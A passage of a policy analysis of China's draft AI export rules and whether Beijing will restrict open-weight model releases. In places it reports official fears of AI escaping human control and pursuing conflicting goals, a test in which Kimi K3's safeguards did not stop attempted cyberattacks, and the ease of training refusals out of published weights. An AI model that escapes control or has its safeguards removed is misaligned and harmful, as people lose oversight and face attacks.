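The clause could also help open source. Earlier policy documents praised open-source AI but gave no lab a right to publish. If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licence, a lab will at least be able to cite a written rule when an official delays a release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the distinction between access and transfer could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive technology.

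The draft is much milder than the strictest ideas of the summer. Like the court-journal proposal, it has three levels of control, but it prohibits only certain kinds of data, use and hacking tools, and does not ban models merely for being very capable. Like the plan the Financial Times described, it keeps access as a service open, but it allows downloads under an easy licence, whereas that plan would have curbed them.

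### Registration, and the first two companies

The catalogue is only a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on it, including for exports already under way. They must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed.

The announcement requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. MOFCOM can add cases by notice. Open-sourcing is not a named case, but an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so a cautious company would register. The form asks for the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of the export. These questions suit a sale to one customer much better than an upload that anyone can download for free.

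The announcement does not describe any step at which MOFCOM approves or rejects a registration. In the full version of the ministry's answers, the spokesperson said the purposes of registration were to learn about demand for exports, improve management and guard against potential risks.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then "completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing". Shangyou News, a Chinese news site, reposted the text as *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this "state approval", but the Chinese word is *dengji* (registration), and nothing in the post shows that officials evaluated and approved the models.

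The post doesn't name the releases or make clear whether each company did both the open-sourcing and the overseas licensing. DeepSeek may have published something while MiniMax licensed a model to a foreign customer. One possible match is DeepInfer, DeepSeek's internal software for running trained models, which the company open-sourced on 20 October. That release appears among the related headlines on Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a short news item about the post. The date fits, but neither DeepSeek nor Yuyuan Tantian has publicly linked DeepInfer to the post. If DeepInfer was the release, the case is weak evidence about weights, because DeepInfer is not a model.

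Yuyuan Tantian wrote the post to answer fears that China was moving to block AI exports. The account probably has good official contacts, but it gave no source for the registrations. The reported registrations are best read as a sign that officials wanted the first open release under the new system to look easy.

Z.ai, one of the companies in the summer's talks, also published a new model, GLM-5.3, around this time. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights were available to download. Yuyuan Tantian did not mention Z.ai, so it is unclear whether the company registered or needed to. The draft had not stopped open releases in its first week, judging by what the labs released, which is the test Gradient Flow proposed.

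Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some AI entries to keep up with the industry and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. They said the companies now want clearer guidance on how to comply.

The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Until then the automatic licence for open-source releases remains a proposal, and the ministries can still change its terms.

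## Why would Beijing restrict open releases, and why would it keep allowing them?

Open releases already bring China foreign users, goodwill and some relief from its shortage of chips. The harms that might lead Beijing to restrict them, such as a large cyberattack with a Chinese model, have mostly not happened. This helps explain why officials discussed limits in the summer of 2026 but proposed an easily obtained licence in October, though a single serious incident could change their minds.

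### What China gains

Many foreign developers use Chinese models. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Downloads are a rough measure of use, though, because one company may download the same model many times and another may never use what it downloads.

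Some of the best evidence that American companies use Chinese open-weight models comes from American politicians who want them to do so less. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a joint report on the subject. It found that companies across the American economy already use these models widely, though much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It attributed the demand to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier.

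Their three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer support, coding and inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb's customised Qwen models include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

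The chairs call open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They compare it to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs the Chinese models it uses on American infrastructure, so nobody in China can switch them off, and Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Beijing has influence over such users mainly because they may want the next version. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the state a smaller role than the chairs do. It describes state support as substantial but not the only cause of the models' success, and says there is no guarantee that the support will continue.

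The success of Chinese open models in America may also provoke a ban there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", Lawfare reports. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. If Washington banned Chinese models, Beijing would lose less by restricting their open release.

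Beijing would also have to consider developing countries before restricting open releases. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai, and the Jamestown Foundation describes access to models as the organization's main offer to them. It quotes the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin on "using technology to carry rules", the argument that countries which adopt open Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

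Open weights also push down the prices of closed American models. Any cloud provider with suitable chips can run a published model and sell access to it, so providers have to compete on price. In a September 2026 essay, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li estimated that closed American models cost from a few times to more than ten times as much to use as comparable leading Chinese open models. Webster suggests that this price pressure may appeal to Chinese leaders who want to retaliate against American chip controls.

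Publishing weights also helps labs that are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A lab with few chips must divide them between serving users and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, foreign companies can serve many of the users on their own hardware. Those companies also collect the revenue, which probably explains why Moonshot and then Alibaba began asking outside providers for a share.

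The publicity from an open release can bring a young company investors and staff. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview that openness made a company famous and brought some business. Li added that a Chinese company could not otherwise enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

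Beijing could try to keep these benefits while holding back only the newest models. This would work for a while because older weights would stay online. But American companies chose Chinese models partly for their near-frontier performance, and they have alternatives. In August 2026, Meta published an open-weight version of its strongest model, Muse Glimmer. A Chinese lab that released only last year's models would gradually lose users to companies like Meta.

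### The dangers that could outweigh the gains

Webster doubts the common view that the Communist Party will close models to keep them away from dissidents, because the Party already polices China's internet closely. To reach many people, a dissident has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, whatever model wrote the message. The strongest models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Discontent wide enough to overwhelm the security services would threaten the Party with or without AI.

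The argument is persuasive about organised revolt inside China. It applies less well to critics abroad who use Chinese models to write political material, but those critics can use American models instead, so closing Chinese ones would achieve little.

Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more likely reason for a restriction. Chinese officials already worry about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. Two sources for Reuters' July report on the talks said the authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against China, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first restricted it to selected American organisations. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects that China may similarly restrict its own models. He told the South China Morning Post that as open models become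 nearly as risky as Mythos, Beijing may find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 8 July 2026).

Two weeks later, government testers in Britain and the United States published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July. It placed Moonshot's model significantly below the strongest American models but above GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model for hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, though the network was weakly defended and nobody was monitoring it. Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the assessment, and Beijing did not stop the release.

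The gap with the American models may not last. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found the difference in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. According to Zhou Li, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored higher than Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, though a good score on that test does not mean the model can carry out an attack. Still, Webster says the Silicon Valley consensus is a lag of about six months, and The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cited estimates in July that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos. On either estimate, officials would face the question by about the end of 2026.

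They might allow the release even then. Webster argues that China was already very exposed to American sabotage and espionage, so a strong open model would mostly change the form of that threat. An attacker also needs skill and computing power. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos took a team of security experts and a large amount of hardware. A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that most people cannot run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which can, has better ones. But skill is becoming less of a barrier. K3 worked through its one successful attack without an expert guiding each step, and future models will presumably do so more often.

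Openness also helps defenders. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect, modify and run open-weight models themselves, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November, according to Eastmoney, an NDRC official said a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security emergency. Neither point shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given release.

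A biological or chemical weapon made with the help of an open model could alarm leaders even more. The Chinese scholar Huang Li proposes a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing weights useful for making such weapons or for finding system vulnerabilities. Webster notes that officials could instead, for example, require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. But users can train refusals out of a published model more easily than they can add knowledge it never learned.

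Beijing may also be reluctant to give away a strategic asset. This is a fairly weak reason to restrict releases today, since American labs have better models. It would become much stronger if a Chinese lab took the lead, because publishing its model would give rivals something they could not yet build.

### Loss of control and the promised law

Chinese official writing about AI became more alarmed in November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing warned, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* published the essay on 16 November and ran the passage again on its website eleven days later. China's AI safety framework also warns that AI may begin to accelerate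 its own development, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

Qing also described criminals using open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and said that flaws in widely used open models had harmed companies in dozens of countries. But Qing did not propose closing models in the essay. Qing recommended sharing safety technology as open source and complained that geopolitical rivalry hinders cooperation on open-source sharing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

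Even if Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, they may not restrict open releases early. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that American labs will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first because they are ahead. Beijing could then block the next open release or require a specific safeguard. This approach would work only if the Americans disclosed what went wrong and Chinese labs were far enough behind for officials to act in time. It also wouldn't address model weights that are already online.

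A new law could give officials clearer power to intervene. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's innovation department, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng reports that Wang also offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try new products under supervision with more room for error. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang said China would continue to encourage open AI development.

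China still has no unified national law on AI, as Caixin (2026) noted the next day. The NDRC had also promised faster legislation on 7 July and 31 July, so the November statement was hardly a sudden response to the autumn's warnings. Officials did not announce a limit on publishing weights in any of the three statements.

### The forms a restriction could take

Beijing could restrict open releases without banning them all. The main options differ in their drawbacks and in how easily outsiders could detect them.

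| Form | Main cost to Beijing | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before publication | Small at first, but developers turn to rivals if the wait is long | Longer gaps between a model's launch and the release of its weights |
| Review by capability | Expert testers, slower releases and disputes over the threshold | Published criteria, or several labs closing only their strongest models |
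| Domestic-only release | Foreign adoption of the new models, and a high risk of leaks | Chinese customers have weights that foreigners cannot download |
| Service access without weights | Users who distrust Chinese servers, plus scarce chips to serve the others | Foreigners can pay to use a model but cannot download it |
| Unwritten instructions | Less trust in official promises among labs and foreign users | Leaks, or unexplained changes of plan at several labs |

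Delaying the release of a model's weights would give officials and security teams time to test the model and repair the flaws it finds. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later, on 27 July, which gives outsiders a baseline for spotting delays. If several labs began taking months, official delay would be a plausible explanation, but so would a shortage of staff or a wish to sell access first.

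A capability review with a high threshold could still allow most open releases. But officials would have to measure dangerous skills, which is harder than counting parameters, and developers may improve a model's abilities after the test. Outsiders could easily detect a review if its rules were published, but a private test before each release would look much like a delay.

Releasing weights only within China would preserve the benefits for Chinese government users and for chipmakers, who can tune their products to a model once they have its weights. But every Chinese customer with a copy could leak it. Offering the model only as a service avoids that risk and lets the developer watch for misuse, but it uses chips that open weights would help the lab save. It would also put off foreign customers who, as Z.ai's Li said, won't accept a Chinese company's API.

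An unwritten instruction is the easiest kind of restriction to reverse, because an official can phone a lab with a request and withdraw it a month later without changing any law. It is also the hardest to prove, since both sides may prefer to describe the result as the company's own choice.

### Telling a state order from a business decision

A lab may close a model simply to earn more from it. ByteDance keeps its flagship image and video models closed but publishes others. Moonshot staff told The Strategist in May that the company's researchers favoured open source while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. Official policy allows such choices. The chair's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference urged governments to respect companies' "independent choices", and the NDRC said in July that it wanted open and closed source to prosper together.

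Alibaba's case shows how hard it is to tell why a lab keeps a model closed. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and it also kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Because the company took part in the summer's reported talks on foreign access, an observer could easily link those decisions to the talks.

Webster considers a business reason more likely. Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so it has more hardware for serving users than the start-ups do, and it can sell other products to customers who come for Qwen. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January, months before the reported talks. Engineers wanted to publish the weights in full, while managers placed more value on API revenue.

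On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba said Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist names Xi's call for openness as the likely reason. But Alibaba also followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside providers' revenue, which gave it a commercial reason to publish the model. Political pressure may have played a larger part in the open release than in the closed ones, but the public evidence does not establish that it played a part in either.

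It would be easier to infer a government order if a lab cancelled a release it had already promised, even though cancelling clearly hurt the lab. It would be easier still if several labs with different businesses did so within weeks of one another.
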